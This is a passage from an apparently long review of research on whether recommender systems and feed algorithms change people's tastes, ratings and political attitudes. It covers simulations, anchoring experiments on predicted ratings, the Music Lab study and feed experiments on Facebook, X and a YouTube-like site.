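Some simulations hold tastes fixed to isolate a feedback loop's effect on behaviour. An early example is *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), which simulated 100 users who each chose one new item at every step. The value of each item to each user never changed, and users chose based on how much they expected to like an item and how high it ranked.

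The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Some similarity is desirable because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes.

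With recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With recommenders retrained at every step, on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced, choices became more alike than under ideal recommendations, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. This happened with every method except random recommendation. Users who got less value from their choices generally chose more like their nearest match. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the convergence and increased the value to users.

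Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, set up a similar simulation with two real datasets, the Amazon purchases of 1,021 Americans and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two further years of choices with eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. They also varied the share of choices made from the recommended list, from none to all.

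The study separates individual diversity from collective diversity. Suppose ten people each listen to a different artist, then all start giving half their plays to the same pop star. Each person's listening becomes more varied, but half of all plays now go to one artist. Barlacchi and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and close to 1 when one item gets nearly all of it.

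After two years, the simulated Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, this effect was mild and varied between recommenders. Collective purchases on Amazon generally became more concentrated. For one recommender, the concentration coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. When that recommender supplied 80% of choices instead of 20%, coffee sold 36% more and electrical outlets sold 86% less. Collective concentration changed much less on Last.fm. Netflix's updates slightly reduced concentration, so it does not always increase on a real service.

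Individual diversity, however, fell throughout the two years at every level of reliance on recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But the levels they tested include zero reliance, so at least part of the decline must have another cause.

One possible explanation is the measure itself, which covers a person's whole history. Suppose someone buys coffee and one new item every month. After a month they have bought two things once each, and their Gini coefficient is 0. After a year they have bought coffee twelve times and twelve other things once each, and the coefficient is 0.42, although their habits haven't changed. The simulated people also drew many of their own choices from things they had bought before, and the researchers updated the rule for those choices every month, so tastes were not strictly fixed. The 2017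 simulation therefore shows more clearly that behaviour can converge without any change in taste.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

A field experiment shows how hard it is to tell a changed taste from a changed selection on a real platform. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a campaign on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos, generally under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

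The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from each. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the score of any reminder video for people in the treatment group. It removed the bonus once a person had received one reminder, so the campaign changed at most one video per person, while the app serves the average user about 400 videos a day. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

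During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly analysis gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
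| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No significant difference |

The rise in late-night use was statistically clear in every week, but the later rises in total use were much less certain. If the whole effect came from the extra people who received a reminder, their late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign. That is a surprising result for one short video, and Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large.

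The reminder may have worked as intended for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this could easily be due to chance.

### What the recommender seems to have learned

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It therefore showed them few such videos and collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that data by showing them a celebrity video that would normally have ranked too low to appear. When they responded well, the recommender learned from their response and kept showing them related material after the bonus had ended.

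The researchers couldn't observe the recommender's internal updates, so they looked for signs of learning in the feeds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime, sports and celebrity entertainment, and a smaller share of books, cars and farming. Categories that had previously appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds tended to gain more. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

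But the changes in the feeds were small. Games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, and celebrity entertainment from 2.03% to about 2.04%. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder, so the changes for those who did were probably several times larger. Still, if the recommender had detected a taste for celebrities, it is odd that celebrity entertainment gained less than games, anime or sports. Time of day is another possible explanation, because the recommender takes it into account. If it shows more games and anime at night, people who stay up later will see more of them even if it has learned nothing new about their tastes.

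Luo and colleagues also expected the feeds to change most for people who had received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender could learn the most about them. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The treatment group also watched a larger share of what the app recommended, in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better selection of videos within each category. But as in the cooking example, a keener viewer would also watch a larger share. The researchers' formal model doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it assumes that tastes are fixed and that only the recommender's estimates of them improve.

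A possibility between these two is that people discovered a taste of their own. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn what they like by trying things, and suggests that recommenders favouring popular goods slow this learning. Someone who had never watched celebrity videos might have found that they enjoyed them. What they wanted would then have changed, even if they would always have enjoyed such videos if they had tried them.

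The experiment gives strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use and reasonable evidence that the recommender adapted to people's responses. It can't show whether their tastes changed, because the researchers had no survey or other measure from outside the app. They also didn't measure well-being, so the extra use might mean more enjoyment, less sleep or both.

### A different pool to choose from

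Ranking can also change behaviour by affecting what people make. Hu, Huang and Zhang's *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* analyses an experiment in which a short-video platform in Asia raised the ranking of some creators with fewer than 1,000 followers. These creators received nearly four times as much exposure as similar creators without the boost, and made 5.87% more videos. A separate experiment removed half of small creators' videos from the pool available to some viewers. Those viewers watched 0.33% more on average, although the most active viewers watched less. A platform that looked only at average watch time would therefore have a reason to give small creators less exposure, which might lead them to make fewer videos.

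Creators vary in how much they respond to attention. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users, in which the platform showed some users' posts more often for two weeks. Most people hardly changed their behaviour. Each extra like, reply or other response led the average user to spend about eight more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks, and the most responsive 1% to spend over two minutes more. Extra engagement also led people to post more. If this holds generally, ranking could change which posts are available mainly by influencing the minority of creators who respond strongly.

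Ranking may affect the quality of content as well as its quantity. In the formal model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a recommender that matches viewers to their favourite category regardless of quality gives creators no reason to make an effort, so quality collapses. If the recommender requires a minimum quality, skilled creators do just enough to meet it and the others give up. Viewers in such a market might click less on their favourite topic because the videos had become worse, and in a log this could look like a loss of interest.

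Even showing people a random sample of posts does not remove this problem if the pool of posts changes between two measurements. Suppose someone clicks on 60% of angry political posts and 30% of calm ones. If a fifth of the political posts in the pool are angry and the rest are calm, they will click on 36% of a random sample. If people learn that anger gets attention and the angry share grows to three fifths, the figure rises to 48%. The person would seem to have become more interested in politics, even though they are still just as likely to click on each kind of post.

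Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on persuasion overlooks how feed algorithms gradually change what everyone can see. A short experiment on a few users can't capture this change. *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), a blog post, gives the example of a social media company that turned off ranking for a small share of its users for a few weeks and found that they used the platform less. Those users were still choosing from posts that people had made for a ranked feed, so the experiment shows what happens when one person loses the ranking, but not what the platform would be like if it had never ranked posts.

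### What would show a preference shift

To show a preference shift, a study needs to choose at random who sees more of a topic. Otherwise, people who were already becoming keener on gardening might get more gardening videos, and their growing interest would look like an effect of the feed. The study also needs a control group using the platform over the same period, so that both groups choose from much the same pool of content even if that pool changes.

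The study must also measure preferences outside the system. Researchers could ask people in both groups how much they like gardening, or offer everyone the same ten gardening articles and ten cooking articles on a separate site. Answers can be unreliable, so offering a choice with real consequences, such as a free subscription to one of several magazines, would help. In the sleep-reminder experiment, a test like this could have shown whether people had come to want more celebrity videos or had only received a feed that suited them better.

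Finally, researchers need to follow people up after the exposure ends, because a week of gardening videos may leave someone briefly enthusiastic or briefly sick of them. But exposure can continue after a campaign ends. The sleep campaign lasted eight days, but the treatment group's feeds still differed from the control group's in the following weeks, so we can't tell from their later behaviour which effects would have lasted without further exposure. A clean follow-up would require giving both groups the same feed. Researchers would also need to track people who leave the platform, since departures can look like a change in taste, as on the news site that drives away moderate readers.

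## Do recommendations change what people say they like?

Laboratory experiments avoid the main weakness of logs, because researchers randomly assign what each person sees and then ask everyone the same question. Many experiments on recommenders are about the predicted rating that some services show beside a film or song as an estimate of how much the user will like it.

In an early experiment, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003, *Is seeing believing?*) asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their old one, their new ratings moved in the same direction. This happened even though users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions.

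The result resembles anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to move towards a number the person has just seen. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. People gave higher estimates when the wheel landed on a higher number, although everyone knew that the number was random.

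Memory complicates the film experiment. Someone who saw a film two years ago may not remember how much they liked it, and might sensibly treat the number as a hint. A better test would ask people to rate something they had just watched.

### Television shows and jokes

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes three such tests, later published in full as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars before rating it.

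| When and how the prediction appeared | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 stars. The two predictions were three stars apart and the resulting ratings differed by 0.70 stars, so each star of difference in the prediction shifted ratings by about 0.23 stars.

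The second experiment used a real recommender. Each of 197 people watched a show they had not seen before. Some saw the system's true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. Relative to the true predictions, ratings in the "raised" group were 0.52 stars higher than those in the "lowered" group, or about 0.17 stars for each star of difference in the prediction shown. Showing the true prediction had no effect on the average rating, as one would expect if it was close to what people would have said without it.

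In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes and saw a predicted rating for 40 of the jokes. The researchers had altered 30 of these predictions by between half a star and one and a half stars. Ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star of alteration. The relationship was roughly linear, with no threshold below which people ignored the prediction. The effect varied a great deal between people. Some people's ratings followed the alterations closely, and a few people's moved slightly in the opposite direction.

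*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review by the same researchers, puts the general size of the pull at 0.35 stars for each star of error in the prediction. The television experiments found only about half to two thirds of that, though their samples were small. The pull may be weaker for television because 20 minutes of a programme leaves people with a firmer opinion than a joke does, or stronger for jokes because seeing 40 predictions in a row makes the predictions harder to ignore. In the groups that saw no prediction, people's ratings typically differed by about a star from what the system would have predicted, so an ordinary, unintended error would move a rating by roughly 0.2 to 0.35 stars.

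### A changed report or a changed taste?

Suppose someone would normally give a comedy 3 stars, but sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives it 3.5. They may have enjoyed it just as much as they otherwise would have, and only reported it differently. The prediction may have put them in a good mood, so that they enjoyed this one viewing more. Or they may have come to like this kind of comedy more, in which case they should still rate the film higher next month without seeing a prediction, and should choose more films like it.

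The timing of the prediction helps to separate these possibilities. A prediction shown after the episode can't change how much people enjoyed watching it, only how they sum it up, yet it pulled ratings almost as strongly as one shown beforehand. Much of the effect is therefore probably on how people report their enjoyment. But each group had only about 30 people, so seeing the prediction first may have had an extra effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

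Why people move towards the number is less clear. When the researchers said the system was in early development and its predictions were tentative, the pull was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable the source seems, and not just to the number. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between a pull of 0.70 and one of 0.25 is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

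### Paying for songs

Because ratings are free to give, people might agree with the rating they are shown out of politeness or boredom. The same team tested this by selling digital songs. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments, with 169 college students in all, in which participants named their own price for each song, from 0 to 99 cents. In the first, the star ratings beside the songs were random, but participants believed a system had calculated them from their tastes. In the later experiments, the researchers showed a real recommender's predictions after raising or lowering them.

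People offered more for songs with higher predicted star ratings. Each extra star raised their offers by almost 20%, according to the 2022 review, or by 10 to 15%, according to *Shawn Curley*, a Carlson School of Management page about one of the researchers. If someone would otherwise pay 50 cents for a song, an extra star would add 5 to 10 cents. The effect remained when participants had to listen to a sample before naming a price.

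This result rules out politeness as the whole explanation. It also shows that the prediction and the answer need not be on the same scale, since one was in stars and the other in cents. But it doesn't show that people liked the songs more. Someone buying a song expects to play it many times, and after one hearing may not know how soon they will tire of it. If they believe the system knows their taste, a high prediction gives them good reason to expect more enjoyment later and to pay more for the song. These buyers were harmed by acting on false information, but their taste in music need not have changed.

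### Lists without numbers

The effect seems to depend on showing people a predicted rating. In experiments described in the 2022 review, people's own ratings shifted as usual when lists of top recommendations included predicted ratings, but there was no discernible shift when the lists only presented the items as recommended. Telling people that a system has picked something for them does not appear to be enough to raise their opinion of it. This matters for feeds like TikTok's, which don't show a predicted score beside each video.

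Feeds do display other numbers, such as likes and views. In an experiment with jokes, the average rating from other users shifted people's ratings toward it about as much as a personal prediction did. Showing both had no more effect than showing one.

Services that want to keep showing predicted ratings can reduce the effect on users' own ratings but have not found a way to remove it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested seven ways of displaying a prediction. All seven biased people's ratings, though graphical displays did so less than numbers when people gave their ratings in stars.

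### How a pulled rating gets back into the system

A service that collects ratings usually treats them as accurate measures of what people like, and uses them both to train its recommender and to check its predictions. Suppose a person would give a film 3 stars, but the service shows them a prediction of 4, and seeing it raises their rating to 3.35. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the service records an error of only 0.65 stars. The recorded error is about a third smaller than the real one, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is.

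The recommender then learns from the 3.35 rating. If it predicts 3.35 for the next person with the same taste, that person will give about 3.12, and the one after that about 3.04. An isolated mistake fades in this way because most of each rating still comes from the person's own opinion. But if the owner deliberately displays one star more than the recommender predicts every time, the distortion persists, and ratings in this example settle at about 3.54. The feedback loop has increased the pull on ratings from 0.35 to 0.54, and the owner can cite genuine user ratings as evidence that the film is good.

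These calculations leave out how a recommender uses one person's ratings to make predictions about other people and other films, which could spread the error or dilute it. They also apply only to services that display predictions and learn from ratings, while most large feeds learn mainly from behaviour.

The problem may affect data that researchers rely on. MovieLens is a film recommendation site whose ratings are a standard test for new algorithms. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which documents the site in detail, says its ratings may be biased because users anchor on the predicted rating the site shows them. It lists a legend that explained what each rating meant as another possible anchor, but broad trends in the ratings did not change when the site removed it. MovieLens records when someone enters a rating, not when they watched the film, which makes the effects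 of its recommendations harder to detect.

Ratings are also noisy without any outside influence. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites evidence that the same person rates the same item differently on different occasions. The paper still finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do, which would be hard to explain if the number on the screen mostly determined how people rate.

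### Eight parallel music markets

A larger experiment looked at which items people choose, rather than how they rate or price items already shown to them. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could pick a song to listen to, rate it and then choose whether to download it.

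Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and similar people, so comparing them shows how differently the same market could have turned out.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The hits also differed from world to world. The researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds, and the average difference was larger than between two random halves of the people who hadn't seen the counts.

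The link between a song's success and its quality weakened but did not disappear. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among the independent listeners. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions. In the second, participants who saw the download counts saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second version. The second version is closer to how a recommender works, but it mixes the influence of the counts with the advantage of being at the top of the page.

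Salganik and Watts (2009) later reported similar results with participants who differed considerably in age, behaviour and musical preferences, so the result does not seem to be limited to teenagers.

Music Lab measured downloads, and people could download a song only after choosing to listen to it. A song that more people try will get more downloads even if the proportion who like it stays the same, just as the cooking videos got more clicks because the feed showed more of them.

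### Turning the chart upside down

In a further experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity can become real. They let songs build up download counts, then inverted the counts for some participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, with inflated counts leading to more downloads and deflated counts to fewer. But the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run, so the rankings never settled into the inverted order.

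The false counts also weakened the link between how appealing a song was and how popular it became, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. If a high count made people like whatever they heard, changing which songs had high counts should not have reduced downloads much. It looks as though people followed the chart to songs they didn't care for and then chose not to download them. They may also have lost faith in the chart and listened to fewer songs. Either explanation would mean that people were still judging the songs for themselves.

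People can change their minds about an item without having tried it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens. According to the summary in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), recommendations changed what users believed about films they had not seen, and those beliefs predicted what they went on to watch. A user who now says they would enjoy a certain documentary has new information about it, but may still enjoy the same kinds of film as before.

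### A week later

Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, tested whether an influence on people's interest in new music was still detectable days later. They showed 237 people, mostly students, unfamiliar artists with a note about who liked them on Facebook, and asked how likely they were to check each artist out. At least three days later (5.2 on average), 175 of them returned to listen, without the notes, to three songs by each of several of these artists. The researchers chose these artists at random, so people also heard music that had not interested them.

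| Note shown with the artist | Likelihood of checking the artist out (0–10) | Liking after listening, days later (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| A close friend's name and the number of friends who like the artist | 2.71 | 4.63 |
| A close friend's name | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Number of all Facebook users who like the artist | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Number of friends who like the artist | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| The name of a friend picked at random | 2.08 | 4.57 |

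Notes naming close friends made people more willing to try an artist. After people heard the music, the differences between the notes were no longer significant, and the order had changed. How likely someone had been to check out an artist was only weakly correlated (0.17) with how much they liked the songs.

The experiment found no lasting influence, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The notes had little effect to begin with, a difference of about 0.6 points on an eleven-point scale between the most and least persuasive, and the second session was too small to reliably detect a lasting difference of that size. The notes also contained no predicted ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how long anchoring lasts. Sharma and Cosley thought that the 2003 effect on film ratings was probably short-lived, because people could see the number as they answered. In their 2022 review,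 Adomavicius and colleagues wrote that there had been little research on persistence, and proposed asking people again after a day, three days, a week and a month.

The measured effects are large enough to distort a service's data and cost buyers money, and in Music Lab they determined which middling songs became hits. They are better explained by a change in what people report, expect and try than by a change in what they enjoy. But people also acquire tastes by trying things. Playing a song once because of a false download count may not change someone's taste in music, but a feed that brings back the same style every day for a year might. Music Lab could not test this because each person could take part only once.

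## Do feeds change attitudes and choices in daily use?

Researchers can test the effect of repeated exposure in daily life by changing what people see in their own feeds for weeks or months, then asking them, away from the feed, what they think. The main experiments of this kind have been about politics, and usually measure opinions on issues and affective polarisation (dislike of the other political side). Researchers often measure this dislike with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

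### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran a set of experiments with consenting American users. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) replaced some people's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one and studied them over three months.

People spent much less time on both platforms with the chronological feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the Facebook feed, and posts from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so more of the feed came from sources in the middle. People's opinions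 on issues, feelings about the parties and political knowledge did not change significantly.

Two related experiments also found no effect on polarisation. In one, Facebook removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. In the other, it cut content from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third for three months, which had no measurable effect on eight attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance.

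Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects" on polarisation in individuals, according to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they suggested that the feed change might have been too short, that the platforms had already existed for a long time, or that people also get information elsewhere.

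The experiment also had limits that a longer trial would not remove. The friends of people in the chronological group still had algorithmic feeds, which could influence what they passed on. Milli and colleagues point out that the study could not capture how ranking changes what people post. Around the election, Meta also made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, so for part of the study the control group's feed differed from Facebook's usual one.

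People disagreed about how to describe the results. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reports that Stroud rejected part of Meta executive Nick Clegg's summary because the papers did not support it. A staff member at the journal *Science*, which had published several of the papers, told Meta that its algorithms appeared to be "an important part of what is keeping people divided". Another paper in the project found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook see quite different political news, partly because of the algorithm, but none of the experiments found that this made them dislike each other more.

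Michael Wagner, the academic who assessed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. In a blog post, Cunningham (2023) complained that people had given far too little thought to what the experiments added to existing knowledge.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people lose an algorithmic feed they already have. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching in both directions. The researchers could do this without the company's help because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following".

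The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey fall into four groups, defined by the feed they started on and the feed they were assigned.

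| | Stayed chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
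| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. The priority people gave to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current news rose by 0.12 standard deviations (SD), enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. The uncertainty range is 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

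Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved only 0.017 SD, also in the conservative direction, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Three times as many people had started with the algorithm on as with it off, and the estimate is precise enough to exclude an equal and opposite shift of 0.12 SD.

Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. In the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the researchers attribute this to opinions on current issues being easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, likewise described the results as specific shifts in attitude and not a mass change of beliefs. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's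 (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), she added that about 21% of American adults use X, and that journalists and politicians carry what happens there into the wider debate.

The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

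### What the algorithmic feed contained

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%, but they were still almost twice as common as conservative posts in the algorithmic feeds, partly because 46% of the full sample were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

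Other differences between the feeds were larger. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and from entertainment accounts. Its average post had over 13,000 likes, compared with fewer than 3,000 in the chronological feed.

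Switching feeds brought all these changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them affected opinions. People may have found conservative activists persuasive, or missed reporting that would have given them a different impression of the Trump investigations. A feed that kept the news organisations but promoted the same activists might have had a different effect.

### Why switching off may not undo the effect

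Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises from the accounts people follow. Suppose someone follows 20 accounts that post equally often, and two of them are conservative, so her chronological feed is 10% conservative. She switches to an algorithmic feed that is 20% conservative, likes some of what she sees, and follows three more conservative accounts. If she switches back, five of her 23 accounts are conservative, so her chronological feed is now 22% conservative.

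If an algorithm has already doubled the share of conservative posts a user sees by leading her to follow new accounts, a study that randomly switches it off for people like her may compare a feed that is 20% conservative with one that is 22% conservative. The study would probably find no effect, because it measures only what the algorithm adds to the changes it has already made. This also limits what a legal right to a feed without profiling can achieve, since people who leave the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts they found through it.

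Some evidence supports this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. The number who followed liberal accounts or news outlets did not change significantly. At the end of the experiment, conservative accounts supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts in the chronological feeds of those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, an increase of 60%. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off did not noticeably change whom they followed.

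But no group switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the conclusion that the change in opinions would have lasted is an inference from two separate groups, one that gained the algorithm and one that lost it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to follow activists, so the new follows may be a sign of changed opinions rather than their cause. Opinions could also persist simply because people remember what they have read even after it disappears from their feed.

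The two groups may also differ in ways that affect the results. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. People who chose the chronological feed had also rejected the default algorithmic one, which many had presumably used first. The paper refers to the effects of "initial exposure", but Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid points out that the study doesn't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

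Experiments that take people off a platform partly test this explanation, because someone who deactivates an account also stops seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In the Meta project, deactivation before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. These findings fit the explanation, but deactivation also removes everything else on the platform.

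### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can also study a feed by changing the position of one kind of post and leaving the rest alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, sent it to a server for re-ordering and displayed the result about three seconds later.

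The researchers targeted posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and a biased view of politically disputed facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the re-ranking, such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

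The project consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for seven. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site, "We didn't remove anything", and people who scrolled far enough could still find the posts. In the other, the extension inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so people saw 23% more.

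| Change relative to the control group, in points out of 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Each result from the day after is only just statistically significant. For fewer hostile posts, the margin of error runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. But chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments had different participants and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted, but about three quarters said they had noticed no change in their feeds, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. The researchers detected no difference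 in the effect between Democrats and Republicans.

An increase of 23% had about as much effect as a cut of 91%, which is puzzling. The margins of error are wide, so the true effects could be quite different. The inserted posts may also have stood out more because they came from outside the person's own feed.

Piccardi and colleagues compare a two-point change with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. This gives a sense of scale, but that hostility built up across the country over years, whereas the experiment measured feelings one day after a week of altered feeds. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, and nobody checked whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted any longer. The researchers reply that a platform using such a ranking would apply it continuously.

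Likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly, so a platform might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. However, a study of this size could have missed smaller effects. Participants had to use X in a desktop browser and have a feed with at least 5% political content, which excluded about a quarter of those screened.

### Twenty minutes on a copy of YouTube

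In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one-sided recommendations make people's views more extreme. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans in total.

In the first three, people answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. About a week later, they watched an opening video on the subject and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The researchers took the videos and the links between them from YouTube but altered the mix. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that opposed it, while others got three that agreed and one that opposed it. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and people answered the questions again right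 afterwards.

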